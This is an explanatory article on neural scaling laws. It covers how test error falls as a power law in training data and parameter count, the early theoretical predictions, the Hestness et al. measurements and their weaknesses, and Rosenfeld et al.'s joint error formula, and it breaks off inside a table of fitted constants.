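# Power-law scaling of neural network error with training set size and parameter count

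## What does it mean for error to follow a power law?

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's error to its size and the amount of data it learned from. They usually take the form of a power law, in which multiplying the data by a given factor divides the error by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, 2017) reported such curves in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote error as a single function of data and model size. Developers now use later versions of these formulas to decide how large a network to build and how much data to give it before starting an expensive training run.

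### The quantities

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and N is the number of parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a training set of D examples. D is measured in images for an image classifier and in words or word fragments (tokens) for a language model. A network can do well on its training set by memorising it, so researchers measure its test error, which is its error on new examples.

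For a classifier, the test error can be the share of wrong answers. Language models need a finer measure, because many next words are plausible and a good model divides its probability among them. The standard measure is cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over the test set, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives the right word a probability of 1 has a loss of 0 on that word. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 options has a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, on every word.

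A learning curve plots test error against training set size D, with a separate network trained at each size. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines the error at each size as the average loss on new examples, averaged again over all possible training sets of size D. The second average is needed because a single training set can give unusually low or high error. In practice, researchers estimate this error with one test set and a few training sets of each size.

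The term "learning curve" is ambiguous. Many people who work with neural networks use it for the plot of error against training steps within one run. Viering and Loog call that a training curve, and Hestness and colleagues make the same distinction. A training curve shows how long a network takes to fit one data set, while a learning curve shows how much a larger data set would reduce error. Each point on a learning curve requires a complete training run.

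### The formula

The simplest power law for a learning curve is

error = a × D^(−β)

where a sets the height of the curve and β, the data exponent, sets how fast it falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(error) = log(a) − β × log(D)

which is a straight line with slope −β. That is why these plots nearly always have logarithmic axes. An exponential curve, where each extra thousand examples removes the same fraction of the error, would bend downwards on the same axes.

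On most real tasks the error cannot reach zero. The same opening words can continue in several ways, and some labels in any large data set are wrong. So the formula needs a constant, the irreducible error E:

error = E + a × D^(−β)

With E included, only the reducible part, error minus E, is a straight line on log-log axes. The total error flattens as it nears E. When the error is far above E, E has little effect on the total, so a straight line over a limited range of D is no evidence that E is zero. The formula fails for very small training sets. Hestness and colleagues sketch a learning curve that starts flat, while the network has too few examples to do better than guessing, then follows a power law, and then levels off.

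A curve can also level off because the network is too small. If N stays fixed while D grows, the error settles above the level a larger network would reach. A power law plus a constant fits this case too, but the constant then describes the network rather than the task.

Halving the reducible error requires multiplying the amount of data by k = 2^(1/β), the solution to k^(−β) = 1/2. Of the exponents below, 0.5 is a classical theoretical value, while Hestness and colleagues measured 0.309 for image classification and 0.066 for word-level language modelling.

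| Data exponent | Fall in reducible error from twice the data | Fall from ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% | 4 times |
| 0.309 | 19% | 51% | about 9 times |
| 0.066 | 4.5% | 14% | about 36,000 times |

In the last row, someone who starts with a billion words would need about 36 trillion to halve the error. The multiplier is 2 raised to the power 1/0.066, so it is very sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.066, the multiplier would fall from about 36,000 to about 20,000. It also applies only to reducible error. Hestness and colleagues fitted these two curves without a constant, which treats all of the error as reducible. If a loss of 4 included an irreducible 2, halving the rest would lower the loss only to 3.

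### Why theorists expected 0.5 or 1

An appendix to the Baidu paper describes about the simplest learner possible. It estimates a fair coin's probability of heads as the fraction of heads in D flips. Its error is the distance between that fraction and the true value of one half.

With k heads the error is |k/D − 1/2|, and exactly k heads come up with probability C(D,k)/2^D, where C(D,k) is the number of ways to place k heads among D flips. Multiplying each error by its probability and adding up gives the expected error. Most of the terms cancel, and for even D what remains is

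expected error = C(D, D/2) / 2^(D+1)

Stirling's approximation for factorials turns this into 1/√(2πD), a power law with exponent 0.5. The expected error is about 0.040 after 100 flips and 0.020 after 400. Surplus heads and surplus tails partly cancel, so the typical miscount grows only as √D, and the error, which is the miscount divided by D, falls as 1/√D. Sampling error in opinion polls shrinks with sample size for the same reason.

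The exponent depends on how one scores the learner, though. For the same learner and the same coin flips, the expected squared distance is 1/(4D), which has exponent 1 rather than 0.5. Excess cross-entropy also has exponent 1 here, because when the estimate is close, it is about twice the squared distance, or roughly 1/(2D) on average.

Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto reached these values for much more general machines in *Four Types of Learning Curves* (1992). They used an approximation from statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many parts, to sort learning curves by their behaviour at large D. If the labels contain no noise and exactly one setting of the parameters is correct, the error falls as 1/D. If a whole region of settings is correct, it falls as 1/D². With noisy labels, the error falls as 1/√D for a machine that always gives the same answer to the same input. For a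 machine that answers with probabilities, the error approaches a constant, and the excess over that constant falls as 1/D.

A one-parameter example shows why error falls as 1/D when the data has no noise. Suppose the right answer is "yes" above some unknown point between 0 and 1, and "no" below it. D random examples land about 1/D apart, so they confine the point to a gap about 1/D wide, and the learner can make mistakes only inside that gap.

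Two results from 1993 tied the rate at which error falls to the parameter count. Shun-ichi Amari proved in *A universal theorem on learning curves* that for noiseless two-way classifiers a measure of predictive uncertainty falls as N/D, whatever the architecture. Amari and Murata, in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, allowed for noise and found that the test loss approaches E + N/(2D), provided the model can represent the truth. With one parameter, this matches the coin example. With a million parameters, getting within 0.01 of the irreducible loss would take 50 million examples. Like modern scaling laws, the formula is a constant plus a power of D, but in it the loss rises with N at any given D, because there are more parameters to estimate. This is reasonable when a small model can already represent the truth, but it poorly describes tasks where larger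 networks keep helping.

Another line of theory started from capacity, meaning how many different patterns a class of models can fit. Capacity is usually measured by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues summarise the resulting bounds for a learner that picks the model with the fewest training errors. If the class contains the correct function, the test error is at most of order d/D. If the class may not contain it, the test error exceeds the best the class can do by at most order √(d/D). Up to logarithmic factors, these bounds again have exponents of 1 and 0.5.

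These bounds hold for any distribution of the data, so they are loose, and a real curve can fall much faster. Haussler and colleagues analyse a single-layer network whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and show that for a large network the error must drop to zero once there are about 1.45 examples per weight. They also cite curves from statistical physics with exponents that are neither 1 nor 1/2. When D is smaller than d, as is often the case for large networks, the bounds don't limit the error. Practitioners also enlarge the network as the data grow, so d rises along with D and the guaranteed error falls more slowly. The small exponents that Hestness and colleagues later measured therefore don't contradict these theorems, but they do show that the theorems' assumptions leave out whatever makes real tasks slow to learn.

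### Measurements before 2017

In 1993, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories needed to decide whether a new network for reading handwritten digits was worth three weeks of training. In *Learning Curves*, they extrapolated from smaller training sets. They assumed that as the training set size D grows, test error falls towards a floor E as E + a × D^(−β), while training error rises towards the same floor as E − a × D^(−β). The sum of the two errors is then the constant 2E, and their difference is 2a × D^(−β). Plotted against D on log-log axes, the sum is a flat line whose height gives the floor, and the difference is a straight line whose slope gives the exponent.

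For a simple classifier that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, measurements on up to 2,560 training examples accurately predicted the errors for up to 15,360. For the new network, three measured points were enough to forecast that its error at 60,000 examples would be less than half the old network's, and the full run confirmed this. The exponents lay between 0.5 and 1, as theory predicted. But harder tasks had smaller exponents, and Cortes and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why.

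Experiments on language used much more data. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained four kinds of learner on one million to one billion words of text to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Accuracy was still rising at one billion words. They described the curves as "log-linear", meaning that accuracy rises by a roughly fixed amount each time the data grow tenfold. Hestness and colleagues later interpreted the same results as a power law in the error.

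Banko and Brill's results allow a rough estimate of the exponent. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.24% at a million words to 98.78% at a billion, so error fell about threefold for a thousandfold increase in data. A pure power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.16. The same calculation for "among" and "between" gives 0.09. Two points cannot establish the shape of a curve, and a non-zero floor would raise both values, but both estimates are well below 0.5. Banko and Brill published these results sixteen years before the Baidu study.

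Not everyone who fitted curves found power laws. Viering and Loog collect the comparisons, many of them on decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple tests. In one study, the power law was the best of the candidate formulas on 12 of 14 data sets. Another study covered 121 data sets and found 86 curves that at least one candidate formula fitted well. An exponential did best on 64 of these, and a power law with a constant did best on 13. However, that study scored the formulas on points already observed, and a formula that fits those points well can still extrapolate badly.

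The last large measurement before Hestness came from Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues at Google, in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). They trained a 101-layer image network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million labelled images, then adapted each version to other tasks, such as finding objects in photographs. They concluded that performance "increases logarithmically" with the amount of data. Viering and Loog doubt this because a logarithm grows without limit, so the fit must eventually exceed the maximum possible score.

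That objection is right about very large D, but a logarithm can still fit well over a short range. When β × ln(D) is small, D^(−β) is close to 1 − β × ln(D), so a shallow power law looks logarithmic. Sun and colleagues had a thirtyfold range of data. Over that range, a power law with an exponent of 0.066 and a logarithm that matches it at both ends never differ by more than about 0.6% of the starting error, so Sun and colleagues could not have distinguished the two with only four points.

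The experiment was also not quite a learning curve in the sense used here. The images were used to train the network for one task, but the score came from another, and the network stayed the same size throughout. Sun and colleagues reported that a 50-layer network gained less from the 300 million images than a 152-layer one. They also warned that their results probably understate what the extra data could do, because they based their training settings on experience with about a million images.

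## What did Hestness and colleagues measure?

Hestness and colleagues searched again for the best network each time they enlarged the training set, so each point on their main curves is the lowest error they could find with that much data. Sun and colleagues kept their network the same size as they added data, so their curve reflected both the benefit of more images and the limits of that network. The experiments by Hestness and colleagues took about 50 GPU-years, the work one graphics processor (GPU) would do in 50 years.

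### The procedure

For each task, Hestness and colleagues chose an architecture that had recently achieved one of the best published results on a large data set. An architecture is a network design that engineers can build at many sizes. They first reproduced the published result. Then they shuffled the training set and cut it into shards containing 0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, with sizes spanning two to three orders of magnitude. Shuffling gives the small shards roughly the same mix of examples as the full set. They scored every network on the same validation set, which shared no examples with any shard.

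They counted only the data that a network received. For example, they cut off sequences after 150 characters when training character-level language models, so the discarded text did not count towards D.

Next, Hestness and colleagues removed regularisation, the techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training set too closely. Weight decay, for example, pulls the parameters towards zero. Regularisation can make a network behave like a smaller one, and they wanted the parameter count to reflect real capacity. However, the translation results they report still used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Runs without dropout gave similar exponents.

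Hestness and colleagues began the search with the smallest shard. They trained networks with different numbers of layers and different layer widths, and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They then found a good network for the largest shard and worked upwards through the shards in between. For each of these, they scaled up the best network from the previous shard, usually in proportion to the data or somewhat more slowly, and trained a random sample of candidates around that size. In most cases they also varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the number of examples in each step.

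Hestness and colleagues usually used the same validation set to choose the best model and to measure its error. The lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be slightly too low. This bias is small when the validation set is large, and it changes the exponent only if the search for the best model was more thorough at some data sizes than at others. For translation, they avoided the problem by evaluating the chosen models on separate test sets.

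### The exponents

On every task, the error was close to a straight line on log-log axes over some range of D. Most of the networks were recurrent, meaning they process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward from earlier items. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks are both recurrent. Attention gives the part of a network that produces the output direct access to the relevant parts of the input. ResNets are image networks in which shortcuts let signals bypass layers.

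| Task | Network | Training data | Error measure | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | LSTM with attention | Shards of 4.5 million sentence pairs | Wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Predicting the next word | LSTM | 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word corpus | Cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Predicting the next word | Recurrent highway network | Same | Cross-entropy | 0.070 |
| Predicting the next character | Recurrent highway network | 0.01% to 4% of the same corpus | Cross-entropy | 0.094 |
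| Classifying ImageNet photographs | ResNet | 1 to 800 images in each of 1,000 classes | Top-1 error | 0.309 |
| | | | Cross-entropy | 0.350 |
| | | | Top-5 error | 0.488 |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2 | Shards of 11,940 hours of audio | Wrong characters | 0.299 |
| Speech recognition | Recurrent network with attention | Same | Wrong characters | 0.296 |

Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which the right class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

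Doubling the data therefore cuts the error by about 19% in speech recognition, 8.5% in translation and 6% in character-level language modelling. All the exponents are below the 0.5 that theorists expected for noisy data, and those for language modelling are the lowest. Within a task, changing the architecture or the training algorithm mostly moved the curve up or down and had little effect on its slope.

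Hestness and colleagues give the word-level exponent as 0.0656 to within 1% for both LSTMs and highway networks. In their appendix, however, the highway network's exponent is 0.070, nearly 7% higher. The difference is small for an exponent, but it exceeds the stated margin.

### Why a single network gave a steeper curve

In the translation experiments, the team also trained networks of fixed size on every shard. They wanted to match the theory of Amari and colleagues as closely as they could, so they used classification error, repeated the training from several random starting points and took the median result. One network had 17 million parameters and the other had 48 million. Both curves fitted the formula

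error = γ + a × D^(−β)

with a relative root-mean-square error below 0.6%. Here γ is the error that remains once the network has run out of capacity. The exponent β was 0.360 for the smaller network and 0.300 for the larger one. When the team instead took the best network at each data size, the exponent was only 0.128.

The two kinds of exponent describe different quantities. The 0.360 and 0.300 apply only to the part of the error above γ, while the 0.128 applies to the whole error. On log-log axes, the steepness of a fixed network's total error at any point is

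β × (error − γ) / error

which is β multiplied by the share of the error that more data could still remove from that network. With β = 0.300, the steepness is 0.128 when this share is 43%.

The curve of best networks is the lower envelope of all the fixed-size curves. It touches each network's curve at the data size where that network is the best, and never rises above that curve. Because the curves are smooth, they have the same slope where they touch. If the fits are accurate, this means the 48-million-parameter network was the best choice when 43% of its error lay above γ, and the 17-million-parameter network when 36% did. More data could not have reduced the rest, which was more than half of each network's error. Moving to a larger network lowers γ, and repeated moves produce one long, shallow line.

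The fixed-size runs, with exponents of 0.360 and 0.300, give the fairest comparison with the theoretical 0.5. Both are closer to 0.5 than 0.128 is, but they still fall short. Hestness and colleagues point to two assumptions they could not control: the distribution of the data and whether any setting of the network's parameters could represent the true relationship.

The difference between 0.360 and 0.300 is harder to interpret. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) reports that a power law plus a constant fits classifiers' error well, but that the fitted exponent, scale and constant are individually unstable when the measurements change slightly. A somewhat lower γ and smaller exponent can fit almost the same points.

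The translation exponent of 0.128 is also less secure than most of the others. The team describe it as what the curve would give if projected forward, and their largest training sets produced errors above the trend. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, later measured translation from English to German on 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs. They used transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and fitted

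loss = α × (1/D + C)^p

where C is smaller for networks with more capacity. While 1/D is much larger than C, data is the bottleneck and the loss falls as D^(−p). Once 1/D is much smaller than C, the loss levels off near α × C^p.

Their exponent p was between 0.25 and 0.3, which they describe as in the same range as the 2017 result. That is true of the 48-million-parameter network's exponent of 0.300, but not of the 0.128 for the curve of best networks. Under their formula, if a larger network always replaced one that was running out of capacity, the total loss would keep falling with an exponent of p, so the two studies disagree about that curve. The disagreement has several possible causes, because the studies also used different architectures, error measures and amounts of data, and translated in opposite directions.

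### Running out of capacity

The speech experiments show the same limit more directly. Hestness and colleagues trained Deep Speech 2, a recurrent network developed at Baidu, at three sizes. Its error stopped falling at around 170 hours of audio with 1.7 million parameters, and at around 860 hours with 6 million. The largest version, with 87 million parameters, stayed close to the best results for longer as the data set grew.

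The second network had 3.5 times as many parameters as the first and could benefit from about five times as much audio. Someone who trained only the smallest network would have concluded that more than 170 hours of speech was hardly worth collecting, so the team repeated the search for a good network at every data size.

### The three regions

Hestness and colleagues sketched a learning curve with three regions: guessing, the power law and irreducible error. The guessing region was clear on ImageNet. With fewer than about 25 training images per class, top-1 error stayed close to 99.9% and cross-entropy stayed at or above about 6.9, the values expected from guessing at random among 1,000 classes.

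Where this region ends depends on the training as well as the data. Some networks with badly chosen training settings or starting parameters did no better than guessing, even with enough data for others to follow the power law. The team therefore warn against assuming that a small experiment has reached the power-law region, and they give no general rule for how much data is enough.

Hestness and colleagues confirmed the third region, where more data no longer reduces error, only on toy problems. They therefore did not measure the irreducible error for translation, language modeling, image classification or speech recognition, and fits that omit a constant term for this error can distort the exponents.

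A larger network removed the plateaus in speech recognition, so they were not caused by irreducible error. Hestness and colleagues suggest that practitioners who suspect they have reached irreducible error compare the network with people who have the same information. If people make fewer mistakes, the network's error is still above the irreducible level. Matching or beating people doesn't show that the network has reached that level, because people may also fall short of the best possible performance.

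### How fast the best network grows

The search also produced a second set of curves, with the parameter count of the best network plotted against D. These were roughly power laws too:

best N = σ × D^(β_p)

where β_p is the model-growth exponent and σ is a constant. For ResNets β_p was 0.57. It was 0.69 for two-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks that predicted words, and 0.78 for four-layer LSTMs. Networks that predicted characters had 0.78 or 0.92, depending on the training algorithm.

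With ten times as much data, the best ResNet has about 3.7 times as many parameters, and the best two-layer LSTM has about 4.9 times as many. The team expected β_p to be between 0.5 and 1. If it were above 1, the number of parameters would grow faster than the number of examples, and storing the data would be simpler than training a network. The lower limit comes from theorems showing that a network's capacity can grow faster than its number of parameters. Even on the smallest ImageNet shards, the best ResNets had at least 3.4 million parameters.

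In the character models, β_p depended on the optimizer as well as the data. Hestness and colleagues compared stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the error on each batch, with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Adam lowered the loss by about 5% and left the data exponent almost unchanged. But the best networks trained with Adam had 8 to 11 times as many parameters as those trained with stochastic gradient descent, and β_p rose from 0.78 to 0.92.

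For speech, the team had tried too few network sizes to report a model-growth exponent. Three of them later listed 0.54 for speech and 0.68 for translation. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, combined the data and growth exponents to estimate what ambitious accuracy targets would require. Reducing ImageNet top-1 error from 19.4% to 5%, for example, means dividing it by 3.88. The calculation is

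data multiplier = 3.88^(1/0.309) ≈ 81

parameter multiplier = 81^0.57 ≈ 12

Hestness and colleagues aimed to reduce the loss of word-level language models from 3.37 to 2.48, which would require 100 times the data and 23 times the parameters. They estimated that one pass through the enlarged data on a single processor of the time would take 84 days for images and about 84 years for words.

The language estimate is probably too optimistic. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos chose a target loss of 2.48 because it is near estimates of the lowest loss any model of English could achieve. A learning curve should flatten near that limit, but they extended the straight line to the target.

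Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI later reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a network with 8 times as many parameters needs only about 5 times the data to avoid a penalty from overfitting, or fitting the training set too closely. In the 2017 word models, the same increase in parameters went with about 20 times the data. However, Hestness and colleagues looked for the network size that gave the lowest error on a fixed data set, while Kaplan and colleagues looked for the amount of data that would keep a given network from overfitting.

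### How strong is the evidence?

The study covered an unusually wide range of tasks, but each curve spans a narrow range of either data or error. The ImageNet training subsets ran from 1 to 800 images per class, and networks did little better than guessing until about 25, so the evidence for the power law covers roughly a 32-fold range of data. The word and character curves each cover a 400-fold range of data, but they are shallow. At an exponent of 0.066, the loss falls by only a third over that range.

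As with Sun and colleagues' results, a logarithmic curve is hard to rule out. A logarithmic curve that matches this power law at both ends differs from it by at most about 1.6% of the starting loss, which is close to the 1.5% difference between two-layer and four-layer LSTMs. Viering and Loog object that Hestness and colleagues compared the power law with no other formula and provided no analysis of the goodness of fit. They conclude that this and similar studies show only that power laws are "a good candidate learning curve model".

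The objection is fair, although the team reported a fitting error for the two fixed-size translation networks. Later data support a power law over a longer range, at least for language. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on 22 million to 23 billion tokens and obtained a data exponent of 0.095, though their fits were poor for the smallest data sets.

In several tasks, the error at the largest data sizes was higher than the power law predicted. The word models began to exceed the prediction at 10% of the corpus and the character models at 2%. The team took this as a sign of poor tuning and searched hyperparameters more thoroughly. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap, and the retuned word models had errors on the trend or just above it.

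With this procedure, Hestness and colleagues used the power law to decide which points to retune. They ran another search only when a point lay above the line, and this uneven effort makes a curve look straighter. The retuned networks did achieve lower errors, so the original points had overstated the lowest achievable error. But the procedure cannot establish that more tuning would close the remaining gap. If every upward deviation counts as a tuning failure, a real bend in the curve would be hard to recognise.

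Hardware limits made such a bend even harder to rule out. The team most often ran out of GPU memory when training the largest networks on the largest data sets, and some training runs lasted six weeks. These limits restricted the search most at the large-data end of the curve, which matters most for extrapolation. Including poorly tuned points from that end in a fit would make the exponent too small.

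The exponent depends on the error measure, so the exponents in the table are less comparable between tasks than they appear. For the same ResNets and photographs, halving the top-1 error takes about 9 times the data, halving the cross-entropy about 7 times, and halving the top-5 error about 4 times. All three measures can follow power laws at once. If top-1 error falls as D^(−0.309) and top-5 error as D^(−0.488), then top-5 error is proportional to top-1 error raised to the power 1.58.

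Hestness and colleagues summarise their exponents as lying between 0.07 and 0.35, a range that omits the 0.488 for top-5 error. They note in the appendix that top-5 error is not a true distance between a prediction and the right answer, because it only checks whether the answer is in a set. They also used different measures for different tasks, scoring language models by cross-entropy, translation by wrong tokens and speech by wrong characters. The low exponents for language may therefore reflect the measure as well as the difficulty of the task. The unit of data matters much less, because counting tokens instead of sentences multiplies every D by about the same factor, which leaves the exponent unchanged.

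The exponent also varies between data sets for the same kind of task. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) reports exponents of 0.62 for top-1 error and 0.58 for cross-entropy with a ResNet, compared with 0.309 and 0.350 for ResNets on ImageNet. The plant exponents are uncertain because the curve covers only 900 to 9,000 images, but the gap is large. One possible reason is that ImageNet shows objects in natural surroundings, and an estimated 5% of the labels in its early versions were wrong.

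The method also took too much computation to serve as a forecasting tool. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) points out that Hestness and colleagues had to search through networks at large scale to find the ones that followed the power law. The resulting curves predict the error of the best network for a given amount of data, but they cannot predict the error of a network someone has already chosen.

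## How does error depend on data and model size together?

Predicting a particular network's error requires a formula that includes both its size and the amount of training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues looked for one whose constants they could estimate from small training runs. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues write in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) that they know of no earlier neural network scaling formula that takes more than one input.

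### A rule in place of a search

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided searching among large networks by using a scaling policy, a fixed rule that turns a chosen size into a complete network. In most of their experiments, the rule changed only the network's width. For an image network, this means multiplying the number of channels (the separate feature maps that a layer computes) in every layer by the same factor. Halving the width leaves about a quarter of the parameters, because each layer's parameters connect its channels to those of the previous layer, and both layers have half as many channels.

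The experiments used nine data sets. Six were for image classification: ImageNet, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small photographs in 10 or 100 classes), and three smaller collections of textures, aircraft and human actions. The other three, Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, were text collections for predicting the next word.

For each data set, they took a standard network, varied its size in factors of 4, and cut the training data in factors of 2. On ImageNet, the largest network was a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters, and the training sets ranged from 1/64 of the images to all 1.2 million. They trained each of seven network sizes on each of seven amounts of data, for 49 combinations. The other data sets had between 42 and 48 combinations. On CIFAR10, the standard network had only 0.7 million parameters, so they also enlarged it, up to 64 times.

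The reduced image sets kept the original class proportions, and the reduced text sets were randomly chosen sentences. The test sets stayed at full size. Within a data set, the learning rate, regularisation and other hyperparameters were the same at every size, so anyone could rebuild a network from its size alone.

### From two curves to one formula

Test error as a function of N and D is a surface, which Rosenfeld and colleagues call the error landscape. They started from its slices. With D fixed, larger networks lowered the error roughly as a power law until it levelled off at a height that depended on D. With N fixed, more data lowered the error in the same way, until it levelled off at a height that depended on N. As formulas, these are

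error ≈ b × N^(−β) + (a floor that depends on D)

error ≈ a × D^(−α) + (a floor that depends on N)

Here α is the data exponent and β is the parameter exponent, although the earlier one-variable formulas used β for the data exponent. At this stage, a and α may vary with N, and b and β may vary with D.

Both formulas have to describe the same surface. Suppose N grows without limit while D stays fixed. The N term in the first formula vanishes and only the floor is left. But the second formula must still hold for this enormous network, so that floor must itself fall as a power of D towards some constant. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the other floor must fall as a power of N. A sum of the two power laws and a constant satisfies both conditions. Rosenfeld and colleagues then simplified it by treating a, b, α and β as constants:

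error = E + a × D^(−α) + b × N^(−β)

The derivation shows that this sum, the additive form, is consistent with both slices, but it doesn't rule out other forms. Rosenfeld and colleagues present the additive form as a good approximation rather than the true law.

A made-up example shows how it behaves. Suppose that

error = 0.1 + 10/√D + 10/√N

| D | N | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.30 |
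| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | unlimited | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.12 |

With 10,000 examples, the limited data keeps the error at 0.20 or above for a network of any size. The irreducible error is 0.10, and the total error gets close to it only when both N and D grow. Someone who tried only larger networks might mistake 0.20 for the irreducible error.

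Treating the four quantities as constants implies that extra data removes the same amount of error whatever the size of the network. In the example, going from 10,000 to a million examples lowers the error by 0.09 for every N. Later measurements on language models contradict this. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that the coefficient and exponent of the data term change with N, which the unsimplified formula allows. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the additive form is least accurate when N is very large relative to D or D is very large relative to N.

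### Joining the curve to random guessing

Rosenfeld and colleagues set five requirements for their formula. With no data or no parameters, the error should equal that of random guessing. At fixed D it should fall with N as a power law and then level off, and it should do the same with D at fixed N. Some error should remain however large both become. The error should vary smoothly with N and D and never rise as either grows.

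The additive form fails the first requirement. In the example above, the data term alone is 1 when D = 100, so the predicted error exceeds 100%. As D approaches zero, the predicted error grows without limit, but a real classifier with 10 equally common classes can do no worse than guessing, which gives 90% error.

To fix this, they put the additive form inside another function, which they call an envelope. They write it with complex numbers, but it is equivalent to

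s = c + D^(−α) + b × N^(−β)

error = g × s / √(s² + η²)

where g is the error of random guessing and η is a constant that sets where the curve leaves the guessing level. When s is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error is close to g. When s is much smaller than η, the error is about g × s/η, which is the additive form again, multiplied by a constant. The coefficient a has disappeared because multiplying s and η by the same number changes nothing, so they were free to set it to 1.

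Rosenfeld and colleagues call their choice of this envelope "solely a convenience one", and other functions would also join the two regions. For example, Caballero and colleagues add the reciprocals of the scaling formula and the guessing level, then take the reciprocal of the sum.

The guessing level is easy to calculate for images in equally common classes, but for text it is less clear what guessing means. A model with no data can only spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary, which for Penn Treebank's 10,000 words gives a loss of about 9.2. A tiny model with plenty of data does much better because it can at least learn which words are common. The formula uses one guessing level for both cases, which Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated from the measurements as 6.1 for Penn Treebank. They acknowledge that using a single level causes visible deviations on WikiText-103.

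### How large a model is worth training

With constants in hand, the formula can answer a practical question: if the data are limited, how large a network is worth training? Making the network larger lowers only the N term. Once that term is much smaller than the data term, further growth achieves little. Rosenfeld and colleagues choose a threshold T, such as 10, and stop when the data term is T times the N term:

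D^(−α) = T × b × N^(−β)

Solving for N gives the largest useful model,

N_max = (b × T)^(1/β) × D^(α/β)

In the example, the two terms have equal coefficients, so b = 1 after dividing by a, and both exponents are 0.5. With T = 10 and D = 10,000, this gives N_max = 10² × 10,000, or a million parameters. That is the second row of the table, where the N term has shrunk to 0.01 and an infinitely large network would improve the error only from 0.21 to 0.20. The same reasoning gives the largest useful data set for a network of fixed size:

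D_max = (T/b)^(1/α) × N^(β/α)

where T is now how many times larger the N term is than the data term. Rosenfeld and colleagues also used the formula to find the combination of N and D that reaches a given error with the least computation.

For ImageNet, the fitted constants are α = 0.75, β = 0.61 and b = 0.76. These and the other fitted values make sense only if D and N are fractions of the full data set and of the standard network. On that reading, the largest useful network for all of ImageNet at T = 10 is about 28 times the size of ResNet-50, or roughly 700 million parameters. This estimate is a large extrapolation, because ResNet-50 was the largest network measured.

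The largest useful ImageNet model grows as D^(0.75/0.61), or about D^1.23, so doubling the data makes it about 2.3 times as large. Hestness and colleagues found that the best ResNet grows only as D^0.57, or about 1.5 times for each doubling. The two sizes are defined differently. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula, the error never rises with N, so no size is best and the threshold only marks where the gains become small. Hestness and colleagues looked for the size with the lowest error, since a network can be too large for its data. In a mild case of this from the 2019 experiments, the test error on the human-action images rose again for the largest networks although the training error did not, and the formula cannot reproduce that rise.

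### How well the formula fits

Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted each data set separately, choosing the constants that minimised the squares of the relative deviations,

(predicted error − measured error) / measured error

They used ten-fold cross-validation, fitting the formula to nine-tenths of the combinations of data and model size, predicting the error for the rest, and repeating until they had predicted every combination. Even on the worst data set, the relative deviation of predicted from true error had a mean below 1% and a standard deviation below 5%. The standard deviation is the better measure of accuracy, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the mean. For a network with a true error of 30%, a deviation of 5% is 1.5 percentage points.

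The formula has five adjustable constants for images and six for text, and is fitted to at least 42 measurements. The close fit is therefore good evidence that the surface has a simple shape, but weaker evidence for the individual constants. The last column below shows the error that the fitted formula approaches as N and D grow without limit, as a percentage of wrong answers for images and as cross-entropy for text. Wide ResNets are ResNets with extra channels, AWD-LSTM is a heavily regularised LSTM, and Transformer-XL is a transformer that carries over information from earlier text.

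| Data set | Size | Standard network | α (data) | β (parameters) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 million images | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 19% |
| CIFAR10 | 60,000 images | Wide ResNet | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0% |
| CIFAR100 | 60,000 images | Wide ResNet | 0.70 | 0.51 | 10% |
| Textures (DTD) | 5,640 images | Wide ResNet | 0.40 | 1.16 | 0% |
| Aircraft | 10,000 images | Wide ResNet | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0% |
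| Human actions (UCF101) | 13,320 images | Wide ResNet | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0% |
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million words | AWD-LSTM | 0.81 | 0.34 | 3.8 |
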